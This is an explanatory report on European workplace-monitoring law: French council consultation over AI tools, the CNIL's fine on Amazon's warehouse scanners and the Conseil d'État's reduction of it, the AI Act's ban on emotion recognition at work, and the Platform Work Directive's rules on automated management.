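Refusing to consult often delays the employer more than consulting would have. If CS Group had opened a consultation on 17 September 2025, it could have finished by mid-November, even with an expert involved. The court's order came at the end of January 2026, before consultation had begun, and the old software's licence had expired in the meantime. France Télévisions told its council about the wider rollout of MedIAGen in February 2025, and by September it was under a court order to consult.

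It is harder to say what councils gain from these orders. The orders don't cover what happens once consultation starts, so they cannot show whether any employer changed a tool after hearing its council. A suspension gives the council some bargaining power while it lasts, particularly if the employer has already paid for licences or training. Councils are now applying the same pressure to job cuts. Paquette's *LSA, l’Usine Nouvelle… la justice retoque le remplacement des journalistes par l’IA* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a plan by Infopro Digital, France's largest trade-press group, to replace several journalists with AI was on hold after a court ruling. Later that month a union at RATP, the Paris transport operator, issued a formal warning to management over what it called a failure to consult on AI, according to ActuIA's *IA à la RATP* (2026).

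Employers can lower the risk with little effort by telling the council about a trial before it begins. CMS notes that some recent collective agreements require this, and that councils are less likely to demand a consultation during a trial they already know about.

### Tools that do monitor staff

Most of the tools in these cases wrote, transcribed or summarised text, and none of the employers had bought them to monitor staff. CS Group's skills software became a way to assess people only because managers were going to use its data in annual reviews.

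Article L. 2312-38 of the Labour Code separately requires an employer to inform and consult the CSE before deciding to introduce any means or technique that allows it to monitor employees' activity. CS Group's council also cited this article, but the judge decided the case on Article L. 2312-8 alone.

The separate rule removes several defences that employers used in the other cases. The council does not have to show that the technology is new, so an employer could not rely on continuity with older software, as France Télévisions did for Raiponse. The council also does not have to show an effect on working conditions, the requirement that defeated the Copilot council. Because the article refers to what a tool permits, an employer should not be able to avoid consultation by promising not to monitor anyone. German courts read their own clause similarly, although the French rule leads only to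 an opinion from the council.

An employer could still argue that it has not decided anything yet. The Paris order of January 2024 addressed this argument for the same kind of tool. Employees entered the time they spent on each task, and the system could compare it with a preset standard time. The judge accepted that a preliminary study needs no consultation, but required consultation before any final measure to monitor employees' activity.

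Session logs of AI agents would probably fall under the same rule, since they also record what the employee did. Suppose a company tries out a coding agent with twenty volunteers for four months. Under the reasoning in the Copilot case, it can wait to consult the CSE about the agent. But hardly any company would let an agent work on its systems without logs, so a company has usually decided to keep logs before the trial starts, whichever agent it ends up buying. If so, it must consult the CSE about the logs before the trial. None of the French courts in the cases described here has decided this point, and an employer might argue that logging is merely part of the test.

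The CS Group order suggests that a company must consult its council again when a new use of the same software changes its effect on employees. On the Nanterre judge's reasoning, a company that consulted its council on logs for its security team would have to consult it again before letting managers use the logs in appraisals. The company could then go ahead against the council's advice, and employees would have to rely on data-protection law, which the French data regulator enforces, to limit what the company records.

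## The fine for Amazon's warehouse scanners in France

In January 2024 France's data regulator, the CNIL (Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés), announced a €32 million fine under data-protection law for Amazon France Logistique, which runs Amazon's large French warehouses. The case was mainly about warehouse workers' handheld scanners. In December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million. The court accepted the measurements that the CNIL had called illegal, but agreed that Amazon kept the results for too long.

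### What the scanners recorded

A warehouse worker's scanner identifies the worker, gives instructions and reads barcodes. Amazon distinguishes four "direct tasks" (receiving, storing, picking and packing items) from indirect ones such as moving bins or training a new colleague. Workers on direct tasks scan constantly, so the scanner records their activity almost continuously, while the record of indirect tasks is much less complete.

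According to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a close reading of the CNIL's decision, Amazon tracked 43 quality indicators through the scanners. Supervisors could see a worker's latest error, the time of each scan, the number of items scanned in the past hour, the time worked and any interruptions. They could view the past 31 days as raw data or as hourly, daily and weekly statistics. Someone who stored 200 items an hour for seven hours a day would generate about 31,000 timed scans in 22 working days.

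The dispute centred on three indicators:

- "Stow Machine Gun" signalled an error when a worker storing items scanned one less than 1.25 seconds after the last. Despite its name, it caught people who worked too fast.
- "Idle time" signalled that a scanner had been inactive for ten minutes or more during a direct task. It appeared as a blue bar on supervisors' screens.
- "Latency under ten minutes" signalled interruptions of between one and ten minutes. Amazon told the CNIL that it covered critical moments of the day, at the start and end of shifts and breaks.

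Amazon used these numbers to decide who should get an "awareness letter" to discuss whether they needed retraining. It sent one to anyone who built up too much idle time, or whose weekly performance fell more than 10 per cent below the previous week's. The CNIL found that disciplinary sanctions followed such letters.

### From complaints to a €32 million fine

According to the CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), the regulator began investigating after press articles about Amazon's practices and also received several complaints from employees. In November 2019 its inspectors visited the company's offices and two warehouses, Lauwin-Planque and Montélimar, where 2,714 employees and more than 3,000 temporary workers then worked. The CNIL fined the company four years later. Wolters Kluwer likens the CNIL's role to that of a labour inspectorate and sees this as an advantage, because the GDPR otherwise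 relies heavily on individual workers asserting their rights against the employer they depend on.

Amazon justified the monitoring by its legitimate interests, the usual legal ground. It said that a worker who stores an item in less than 1.25 seconds has probably made an inventory error or created a safety risk, because the job involves several actions, such as scanning the item and then its location. In a public statement reported by SecurityWeek, it added that the indicator helped ensure that staff checked items for damage and kept a proper posture. It said it measured idle time to investigate supply chain problems quickly, not to control workers' every movement. A spokesperson quoted in Insurance Journal's *French Regulator Fines Amazon for ‘Intrusive’ Staff Surveillance* (2024) called such systems "industry standard" and necessary for safety, quality and efficiency.

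Amazon's defence is more convincing for the speed signal than for idle time. Amazon told the CNIL that a scanner typically goes idle because of a technical fault, a worker who has not mastered the task, or a worker taking excessive unauthorised breaks. The first two are reasons to send help, but the third is a disciplinary matter, and the awareness letters show that Amazon did use idle time to manage individual workers.

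The CNIL accepted that Amazon's heavy workload and high performance targets could justify the scanner system, and that the company needed to monitor the handling of goods precisely. But it held that none of the three indicators could rest on legitimate interests, because each was excessive for its purpose. The speed signal let Amazon monitor every item a worker stored to the nearest second. The other two meant that workers might have to justify any interruption, however short. Amazon already had many other real-time indicators to protect quality and safety.

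The CNIL also drew on French labour law, which lets employers restrict workers' rights only where the nature of the task justifies it and the restriction is proportionate. It used this rule to help decide which interests count as legitimate.

### Data minimisation applied to a month of scans

Separately from the three indicators, the CNIL objected to how much data Amazon kept. Applying the minimisation principle, it considered how much detail each use of the data required. The table shows its conclusions.

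| What Amazon used the data for | What the CNIL thought sufficient |
|---|---|
| Coaching workers or moving them to another task during the shift | Real-time data, plus a selection of aggregated data, for example by week |
| Planning work and putting teams together | Statistics per employee, for example by week |
| Weekly appraisal and training | Statistics per employee, for example by week, with no record of idle periods over ten minutes |

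Amazon instead kept all the data and the resulting statistics on every worker, including temporary staff, for 31 days. The CNIL's reasoning is clearest for training. If a worker keeps making the same mistake because nobody has explained the task properly, a weekly summary will show it, so a trainer does not need to know the exact time of a mistake made three weeks earlier.

The regulator also found simpler breaches. Until April 2020, Amazon did not make sure that temporary workers received its privacy policy before the scanners began collecting their data. Its French warehouses had about 21,000 temporary workers in 2019, compared with 6,200 employees. Signs and other documents did not properly inform staff and visitors about video surveillance. Several people shared one account for the video software, which made it harder to trace who had looked at the footage, and the account's password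 was weak.

In setting the fine, the CNIL considered that the scanners tracked the work of several thousand people continuously, in far more detail than older monitoring methods, and put those workers under constant pressure. It also reasoned that this pressure contributed directly to Amazon's profits and gave the company an advantage over other online retailers.

During the proceedings, Amazon announced that it would switch off the speed signal, raise the idle-time threshold from 10 to 30 minutes and cut data retention from 31 days to 7. The CNIL based the fine on the system as it was when its inspectors examined it.

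### What the Conseil d'État changed

Amazon appealed in March 2024, and on 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État annulled the CNIL's findings on all three indicators (case 492830). The court held that the indicators did not go beyond what Amazon's legitimate interests required, or excessively infringe workers' rights to privacy or to healthy and safe working conditions, according to the summary in *Flash 1 2026* (2026) from ACA-Europe, the association of the EU's supreme administrative courts.

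PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* gives the court's reasons. The speed signal applied to only one of the four direct tasks and was meant to find handling and storage errors, so it did not dictate how fast anyone had to work. The idle-time signal was triggered only by more than ten consecutive minutes of inactivity and did not govern the breaks workers are entitled to by law. The latency signal covered only the moments just before and after scheduled breaks.

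The CNIL and the court disagreed partly because they judged different things. The CNIL considered how much the system had to measure. A scanner has to time every scan to detect two that are 1.1 seconds apart, so the worker is observed even when nothing is wrong. The court looked at when each signal was triggered and what it required of the worker. By that standard, a signal triggered only by unusual events seems mild, even though it depends on constant measurement.

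The CNIL and the court also seem to have disagreed about the facts of the latency signal. In its published summary, the CNIL said that any interruption of one to ten minutes during a direct task triggered the signal. The court accepted Amazon's narrower description, under which a four-minute trip to the toilet in the middle of a shift would not have triggered it.

The court upheld the finding on retention. The GDPR requires whoever uses personal data to prove that they comply with the minimisation principle, and Amazon could not show why it needed to keep each indicator for 31 days for each of its purposes, from reassigning workers to appraising them. The court thought Amazon must have known that keeping so much data for so long was unlawful, and called this "serious negligence". Amazon had not contested the findings on temporary workers and video surveillance, so those stood too. French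 law does not require the CNIL to show how it calculates a fine, so it is impossible to say how much of the remaining €15 million is for retention alone.

After the original decision, Botchorichvili wrote in *CNIL sanctions Amazon France Logistique for excessive employee monitoring* that the case showed how high the bar was for monitoring employees. The Conseil d'État's judgment lowers that bar in France for the measurement itself. Regulators elsewhere in the EU could still take the CNIL's stricter view of similar signals, because the court declined to refer questions to the EU Court of Justice, whose answer would have guided every member state.

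### Where the line now runs

A French employer can apparently measure work to the second if each signal has a narrow operational purpose and responds only to unusual events. The idle-time ruling also suggests that an employer may use such signals to notice long unauthorised breaks, as long as the threshold leaves room for ordinary pauses. A screen that showed supervisors every two-minute gap would be much harder to defend, because the court relied on the fact that supervisors had no such screen.

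Retention needs a separate justification for each kind of data and each use. A signal that an item may be on the wrong shelf is useful until someone has checked the shelf, which might take an hour. Training may need a few weeks of summary figures. Amazon's mistake was to apply one retention period to everything. The seven-day period it promised could have the same problem if Amazon still could not explain why it needed to keep each indicator that long, although a short period is easier to justify. The same would apply to session logs that a company keeps for several purposes.

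Who may see the data is less settled. The CNIL held that supervisors who coach or appraise workers do not need access to every detail of the past month, but the court's reported reasoning concerns how long Amazon kept the data, not who could open them. The uncontested finding on the video software shows that an employer must secure its recordings, and that shared accounts are a problem because nobody can tell who has watched the footage.

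Workers got less from the case than the size of the fine suggests. More than six years passed between the inspections and the final ruling, and neither the CNIL nor the court told Amazon to withdraw the scanners. Amazon is now free to restore the speed signal and the ten-minute threshold, if it did change them, because the court found both lawful. The limit on stored data remains, but it does little to reduce the pressure to work faster. Amazon decides when to send awareness letters by comparing one week's performance with the previous week's, so it could keep sending them while storing only the weekly statistics that the CNIL recommended.

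## The EU ban on emotion recognition at work

Amazon's scanners recorded what warehouse workers did. Some employers have gone further and bought software that estimates how their staff feel. The AI Act has banned most uses of this software in EU workplaces since 2 February 2025. Three years earlier, Hungary's data protection authority, the NAIH, applied the GDPR alone to such software in a case about a bank's telephone calls.

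### The Budapest Bank case

Budapest Bank recorded all its customer service calls. Each night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated the caller's emotional state, according to *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a summary that the NAIH wrote and the European Data Protection Board republished. The software then listed customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees chose from the list whom to call back. The bank kept the results with the recordings for 45 days. The software measured silences, moments when people talked over each other, and the speed, volume and tone of their speech, according to Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022).

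CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI voice* reports that the bank analysed both customers' and employees' voices in recorded calls and used the results to rate its call handlers' work.

The bank's privacy notice mentioned quality assurance and complaint prevention but not voice analysis. The bank admitted that it had not told customers about the AI, saying that this would have made the introduction to each call too long. The NAIH required the bank to inform its employees properly, which suggests that it had not done so.

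On 8 February 2022 the NAIH fined the bank 250 million forints (about €650,000), at the time the highest data protection fine in Hungary. It ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions and to continue the rest of the analysis only if it complied with the GDPR. A court later upheld the decision, according to Liber and Bereczki (2025) in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*.

The bank had relied on its legitimate interests in keeping customers and working more efficiently. Its own impact assessment rated the analysis as high-risk but offered no real remedy, and customers had no technical way to object. The NAIH also found that the software was bad at recognising emotions, which weakened the case that the analysis was necessary. DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case resulting in a record GDPR* (2022) explains that the authority thought the benefits of assessing people's emotions would outweigh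 the harm only in rare situations, such as the treatment of some patients.

The NAIH held that employees needed a separate balancing of interests because their subordinate position makes them vulnerable. According to CMS, the authority also hinted that only informed and freely given consent could justify this kind of analysis. Since employees' consent is rarely valid, that would leave employers with almost no lawful ground for analysing their staff's emotions. But the NAIH did not find AI analysis of calls unlawful in itself, so another bank might have hoped to succeed with better paperwork until the AI Act ruled this out for employees' emotions.

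### What the Act prohibits

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits selling, supplying or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Article 3(39) defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The ban does not use that term or mention intentions or biometric data.

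The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), published two days after the ban took effect, reads the ban together with the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. On this reading, the ban covers intentions as well as emotions, but only when they are inferred from biometric data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* doubts that the ban covers intentions, and gives the example of software that predicts from an employee's face on video calls that they are about to resign. The Dutch data protection authority agrees with the Commission. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle the matter. If the court kept to the wording of Article 5(1)(f), it could exclude intentions and could also extend the ban to emotions inferred from written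 text.

The ban's reach also depends on what counts as biometric data. The AI Act's definition covers personal data obtained by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission includes voice, gait, typing rhythm, eye movements, heartbeat and brain activity. Under the GDPR, data are biometric only if they allow or confirm a person's unique identification, a condition the AI Act's definition lacks. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that, under a recital of the AI Act, its concept of biometric data should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR's. If courts did so, most emotion recognition could escape the ban, since a program can detect an angry voice without being able to tell whose it is. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the Commission kept its wider reading in its May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk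 AI.

"Workplace" has a broad meaning too. It includes any physical or virtual place, from a warehouse to a car, where employees, contractors, trainees or volunteers carry out tasks for an organisation. The European Commission also includes job applicants, because the imbalance of power begins at recruitment.

The ban applies to both the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. In a case like the Hungarian one, both the software company and the bank could be liable. The Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear how the ban applies when emotion recognition is only a secondary function, for example in a program that mainly transcribes meetings. An employer that turns on such a function for its staff would probably still be using a banned system.

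The European Commission interprets the medical and safety exception narrowly. Therapeutic uses must involve certified medical devices, and "safety" means protecting life and health, so an employer cannot use the exception to prevent theft or fraud. General stress monitoring does not qualify, nor does detecting burnout or depression among staff. The exception does cover emotion recognition that helps an autistic employee understand colleagues. Even a permitted use must be strictly necessary, with no less intrusive alternative, and the employer may not reuse the data for anything else.

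An employer or provider that breaches the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR's maximum is €20 million or 4 per cent. The Act also allows national laws and collective agreements that protect workers better, so a union could negotiate an agreement that removes even the medical exception.

### Where the Commission draws the line

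The guidelines contain many short examples. The table gives the most relevant ones for employers.

| Use of AI | Commission's view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking call-centre employees' emotions by voice or webcam | Banned | The employees are at work, and voice and face are biometric |
| Tracking callers' emotions by voice | Not banned, but high-risk | The callers are not at work |
| Inferring emotions from how someone types | Banned | Typing rhythm is biometric |
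| Inferring emotions from what someone writes | Outside the ban | Text is not biometric |
| Detecting a driver's or pilot's fatigue | Outside the ban | Fatigue is a physical state |
| Reading the emotional tone of a team's video calls | Banned | A friendly aim, such as preventing conflict, makes no difference |
| Counting how often a newsreader smiles | Outside the ban | The system infers no emotion from the smile |
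| Emotion feedback for an employee's own training, kept from HR | Allowed | The results cannot affect the employee's job |

The last entry has the weakest legal basis. Article 5(1)(f) makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, and training is neither. The Commission presumably reasoned that the ban exists to protect people from their employer's power, so a tool whose results the employer never sees does no harm. That may be sensible policy, but a court could easily reject it, and a call centre that relied on it would be taking a legal risk. Employees would also have to trust that the scores stay with the trainer. A works council, where there is one, could at least ask to check who has access.

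The entry on callers leaves a different gap. A bank could analyse only customers' voices and then rank its call handlers by how many of their callers sounded angry. The software would not infer employees' emotions, so the ban would not seem to apply, although the ranking could be as unpleasant for staff as the one in Budapest. Employees would have to rely on the GDPR, or on a works council if they have one.

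It is also hard to analyse only one side of a conversation. The European Commission accepts that cameras used to detect aggressive behaviour in a stadium will sometimes pick up security staff too. It treats such a system as outside the ban as long as it is not aimed at employees and the operator uses safeguards to avoid screening them. The Future of Privacy Forum considers this treatment superficial, since the Commission's guidelines hardly explain which safeguards would be enough.

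A system that only detects smiles does not count as emotion recognition, but it does if it concludes from a missing smile that a cashier is unhappy or angry with customers. A provider cannot avoid the ban by calling the result an "attitude". It is less clear whether an employer breaks the ban if its software only counts smiles and its managers draw the conclusion themselves. That employer might well be in breach, because Recital 18 of the Act excludes simple detection of expressions unless someone uses it to identify emotions.

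### Two reasons for the ban, and what they justify

The Act's recitals give two main reasons for the ban, one of which is that the science is doubtful. Recital 44 mentions limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review of research on faces by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, which the Commission cites, identified the same three problems. Reliability is limited because people do not consistently scowl when they are angry. Specificity is lacking because people also scowl when they concentrate or when the sun is in their eyes. Generalisability is limited because results from one culture or situation may not hold in another.

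The review is about faces, but voices present much the same difficulty, because someone may speak loudly out of fury or because the line is bad. The Hungarian finding fits this, although it concerned one product in use until 2021, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Better models will probably guess more accurately, especially if they also consider the person's words and situation. But if people scowl the same way when they are angry and when they are concentrating, no model can tell the two apart from the face alone.

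The other reason for the ban is employers' power over workers. A worker cannot easily contest a score that labels them hostile, and they can lose a promotion because of a wrong score. A correct score may be worse for some workers, because it reveals feelings they had chosen to hide. More accurate software would therefore not remove the case for the ban.

Neither reason quite fits the rule the legislators wrote. If the science is too weak to judge a cashier's emotions, it is also too weak to judge those of a bank's customer or a migrant at the border, yet the Act allows those uses under its high-risk rules. The safety exception is odder, since it allows an unreliable tool where a mistake could kill someone. The Commission requires strict necessity and suggests getting a written expert opinion beforehand, which reduces this problem but does not solve it.

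The imbalance of power explains why the ban is confined to work and education, but not why text is exempt. An employer that scores the mood of everyone's emails has as much power over staff as one that scores their voices, and probably has more material. There are two fairly good arguments for the exemption. People choose their words and can reread an email before sending it, while they have much less control over their voice or face. A ban on inferring emotion from text would also be hard to apply to language models, because any chatbot that apologises to an annoyed user has in some sense recognised the annoyance. But this second argument only justifies letting the chatbot respond, not passing a record of the annoyance to the user's manager, which the legislators could have banned separately.

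Employers who want to look after their staff can fairly complain that the ban takes away some useful tools. A company may not use software to look for signs of burnout, even if it means to offer help and staff support the idea. The loss is probably modest, because the ban doesn't cover fatigue detection, the most established safety use, and an employee who wants help can still see a doctor, who may use emotion recognition during an examination. The European Commission also points out that continuous monitoring with wearable devices can itself increase stress.

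The distinction between fatigue and emotion is less clear than the Commission suggests. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that tiredness and pain produce expressions that software can mistake for emotions, and that neither the Act nor the guidelines explain whether a mood is an emotion. A camera that watches for drooping eyelids might record a bored employee as tired. The ban applies to the employer if the software reports boredom, but not if it reports fatigue from the same footage.

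### Enforcement so far

For its first eighteen months, the ban depended on companies obeying it voluntarily, because no one could enforce it. In its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), published in May, the European Commission noted that the enforcement rules would apply only from 2 August 2026 and that member states were still designating their authorities.

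By early December 2026, the enforcement rules had applied for four months, which is little time for an authority starting from scratch. The NAIH took about five months to decide the Budapest Bank case, and the CNIL took more than four years to decide the Amazon case.

The same report considered whether to change the list of banned practices. Several respondents to a public consultation wanted to extend the ban on emotion recognition to other sensitive areas, such as migration. The Commission saw no immediate need to do so because it lacked evidence that the high-risk rules would be insufficient there, but it marked the subject for further consideration. Most member states thought it was too early to make any changes to the list.

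Two months later, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did amend Article 5. It banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, but left the ban on workplace emotion recognition unchanged. It also postponed the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as biometrics and employment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, employers can use emotion tools that fall outside the ban without meeting those duties, though they must still comply with the GDPR.

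In July 2026 the Commission also adopted guidelines on the duty to tell people when an emotion recognition system is analysing them. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* stresses that giving this notice does not make a banned use lawful. Budapest Bank could have fixed part of its GDPR breach by telling its call handlers about the analysis, but an employer that uses emotion recognition in a banned way breaches the AI Act even if it tells its staff everything.

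### What an employer may measure in people who oversee AI

Companies that let AI agents work on their systems often rely on an employee to approve the agent's riskier steps, and the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. An employer therefore has good reason to ask whether that employee is awake and paying attention. The guidelines do not cover this situation, but their examples give a fair idea of what is allowed.

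The ban does not cover software that detects fatigue, because fatigue is a physical state. The Act's examples concern drivers and pilots, but fatigue is a physical state in any job, so an employer could use software to detect that a programmer approving an agent's commands at midnight is exhausted. The GDPR might not allow a camera for this, since the Article 29 Working Party thought webcam monitoring of home workers disproportionate. Employers could often detect exhaustion from shift lengths and approval times instead.

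The Commission's examples about attention come from education. A university may track where students look during an online exam, but it may not use emotion recognition to infer how interested or attentive they are. By analogy, an employer may record whether a reviewer opened the file that the agent wanted to change, and perhaps whether the reviewer looked at it, but calculating an "engagement" score from the reviewer's face would be banned.

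Employers may not use AI to detect stress or boredom unless the stress or boredom creates a specific danger, for instance to someone who works with dangerous machines or chemicals. This exception could cover an operator who supervises an AI system in a chemical plant, but the employer could not use the measurements to assess the operator's performance. It would not cover a reviewer who guards a customer database, however costly a mistake might be, because it protects life and health but not property.

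The ban protects the tone of written instructions least. On the Commission's reading, an employer may use software to search session logs for employees who sound frustrated with the agent. It may also look for written signs that someone intends to misuse the agent, although inferring the same intention from the person's voice would be banned. If the log also records the timing of each keystroke, the employer may not infer emotions from that. Even where the ban doesn't apply, an employer that keeps logs for security and then uses them to score employees' mood for appraisals must comply with the GDPR's purpose limitation, and in Germany it needs the works council's consent. From December 2027 it will probably also have the duties for high-risk AI, since the draft guidelines of May 2026 interpret worker management broadly enough to include monitoring and evaluation.

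An employer that mainly wants to know whether its reviewers catch errors can test this directly by occasionally inserting harmful but disabled commands among the agent's requests and counting how many the reviewers reject. This does not require inferring reviewers' emotions, but the counts are performance data, so data protection law and works councils' rights still apply.

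## The EU's rules on automated management of platform workers

The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition covers every workplace but only one kind of monitoring. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), commonly called the Platform Work Directive, goes much further for people who work through apps such as Uber or Deliveroo. It bars platforms from using several kinds of data, requires them to have people check the software's decisions, and protects the people doing the checking from dismissal. But each member state has to turn a directive into national law, and most governments missed the deadline of 2 December 2026.

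*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. Software does much of what a manager does elsewhere, such as offering jobs, setting the pay for each one and locking workers out. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing.

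The directive's rules on personal data protect everyone who works through a platform, including the genuinely self-employed, but its rules on consultation and on health and safety protect only people with an employment relationship. Platforms often dispute that they employ anyone, so the directive presumes an employment relationship if the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise.

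### What platforms may not record

Under Article 7, a platform may not use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to:

- process data on a person's emotional or psychological state
- process data on private conversations, including those with other workers and their representatives
- collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work
- predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, such as joining a union or taking collective action
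- infer sensitive facts such as ethnic origin, migration status, political opinions, health or union membership
- identify someone by searching a database of biometric data

These bans apply from the start of recruitment, even if the worker consents. The European Data Protection Board considers employees' consent rarely valid, and the European Parliament and Council state in the directive's recitals that platforms should not rely on it at all.

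The first ban is wider than the one in the AI Act, because it covers any personal data and has no medical or safety exception. The AI Act seems to let a delivery company score how angry a courier sounds in written messages to the support desk, but this ban does not. It is less clear whether a ride-hailing app could estimate a driver's tiredness from erratic braking, since the estimate might count as inferring something about the driver's health.

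According to the recitals, the last ban does not stop a platform from asking a driver for a selfie and comparing it with that driver's own stored photo, as long as the GDPR allows this.

Platforms must also give workers a way to contact each other and their representatives privately, and may not monitor what they write there. Couriers for the same app have no shared workplace, so without such a channel they would have trouble organising.

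### What platforms must explain, and to whom

A platform must tell workers which data its monitoring systems collect, for what purpose and who receives them. For systems that take or support decisions, it must also disclose the main parameters, their relative importance and how a worker's behaviour affects the result. Each worker gets a short version of this information by their first working day and can ask for the full version. Workers' representatives get the full version before the platform starts using the system.

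Information about relative importance is probably the most useful part. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a 2020 ruling in which a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully cut riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. Riders could not have spotted this just from knowing that the app recorded attendance, but they could have challenged it much sooner if they had known how heavily absences counted and that the system ignored the reasons for them.

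The directive also requires an impact assessment under the GDPR for every such system. The platform must ask workers and their representatives for their views and give the representatives the finished assessment. The Article 29 Working Party only recommended that ordinary employers involve staff in the assessment.

Before a platform introduces a monitoring or decision-making system, or substantially changes how it uses one, it must consult the workers' representatives. They may bring in an expert of their choice if they need one to form an opinion. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it pays the expert's costs, provided they are proportionate. In this respect the representatives are somewhat better off than a German works council, which has to agree with the employer on the expert. But they cannot veto anything, so they are otherwise much closer to a French CSE.

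The threshold of 250 probably counts only people with an employment relationship, so a platform that classes all its couriers as self-employed could have ten thousand of them in a country and still not have to pay for an expert. It might have no workers' representatives to consult either. The presumption of employment therefore matters for monitoring as well as for sick pay and the minimum wage.

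### People who check the algorithm

Articles 10 and 11 require people to monitor the software. A platform must oversee how individual decisions by its systems affect workers, and evaluate those effects with workers' representatives at least every two years. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed someone's rights, it must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, and may have to modify the system or stop using it.

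The platform must have enough staff to oversee automated decisions. These staff need competence, training and authority, including the authority to override the decisions. They also "shall enjoy protection from dismissal", disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for doing this work. The AI Act also requires competence, training and authority for people who oversee high-risk systems, but it does not give them this protection.

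The protection addresses the pressure on reviewers to defer to automated decisions. Suppose an employee reviews accounts that a fraud detector has flagged and reinstates four drivers out of ten. Each reinstatement takes time and some carry a risk, so a manager may come to see the reviewer as slow or too lenient. If the reviewer's job depends on that manager's opinion, the safest course is to agree with the software. The platform then formally has human oversight, but it doesn't help the drivers.

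How well the directive protects reviewers who override automated decisions will depend on national law. Under Article 23, if a courier shows facts suggesting that a platform dismissed them for using their rights under the directive, the platform generally has to prove that it had another reason. But that article covers people who perform platform work, and a reviewer is more likely to be an ordinary office employee. Unless national law eases the burden of proof, a reviewer who loses their job after too many overrides may have to prove the employer's motive, which is very hard.

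The directive's limits on data do not protect reviewers from monitoring either, for the same reason. Subject to the GDPR and national labour law, a platform may log how long reviewers take over each case and how often they override the software. It has good reason to, since someone who confirms 300 suspensions in an hour is not reviewing them. But a manager could use the same log to push reviewers to work faster.

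A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The directive does not define how much thought this requires, so a platform might have someone click "confirm" on a list. Other duties make that harder. The worker must receive written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and can discuss them with a contact person who has the authority and training to do so. The worker can also request a review, and the platform must reply in writing, with reasons, within two weeks.

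If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. The two weeks run from the adoption of the decision, not from the request for review, so a driver who complains ten days after a suspension would be entitled to a correction within four days but a reply only within fourteen. National legislators will have to resolve this mismatch. They will also have to deal with an exception for people who count as "business users" under an earlier EU regulation on online platforms. The exception may deprive some self-employed people of the right to explanation and review.

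Data protection authorities enforce these articles where they concern personal data, and can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, the Dutch authority fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems. The directive's deadline was still more than three months away, so the fine must rest on older law, presumably the GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions.

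### Who met the deadline

Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had transposed the directive by 2 December 2026. About ten others had finished consulting employers and unions or had published work plans. Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden already met parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus had laws on the employment status of platform workers.

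Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight governments, including those of Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. Germany was the only country to abstain when the Council adopted the directive in October 2024, according to Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026). The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, urged the federal government to present a bill before the deadline (Bronowicka and Kocher, *Employees without Employers*, 2026).

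Until a government writes the directive into national law, a courier generally cannot sue a private platform under the directive itself. The Commission can take late governments to the EU Court of Justice. In 2025, years after the deadline, the court fined Germany €34 million for passing a whistleblower law late, a modest sum for a large state.

A law passed on time may also disappoint unions. The Greek government brought its bill to parliament just before the deadline, and ERT Open's *Delivery* (2026) reports unions' complaints that the government ignored all their comments and favoured the platforms. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports union warnings that some countries plan to weaken existing labour law. The directive forbids governments to use it to justify lowering protection, but someone would have to go to court to enforce that.

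Spain is not among the four, although it has had a law on the subject since 2021. Its Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that food couriers were employees. The "Rider Law" that followed confirmed their status and set rules on algorithmic transparency, according to EUobserver. It gave works councils in all companies, not only platforms, the right to know the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect working conditions.

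Some platforms changed their practices, but Glovo, the largest, kept hiring riders as self-employed. The Spanish authorities are now seeking about €450 million from it in contributions and fines. The new right belongs to works councils, which only employees elect, so it was of little use to Glovo's riders while the company treated them as self-employed. The directive partly fixes this by giving the self-employed their own rights to information about the software.

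### The attempt to cover all workers

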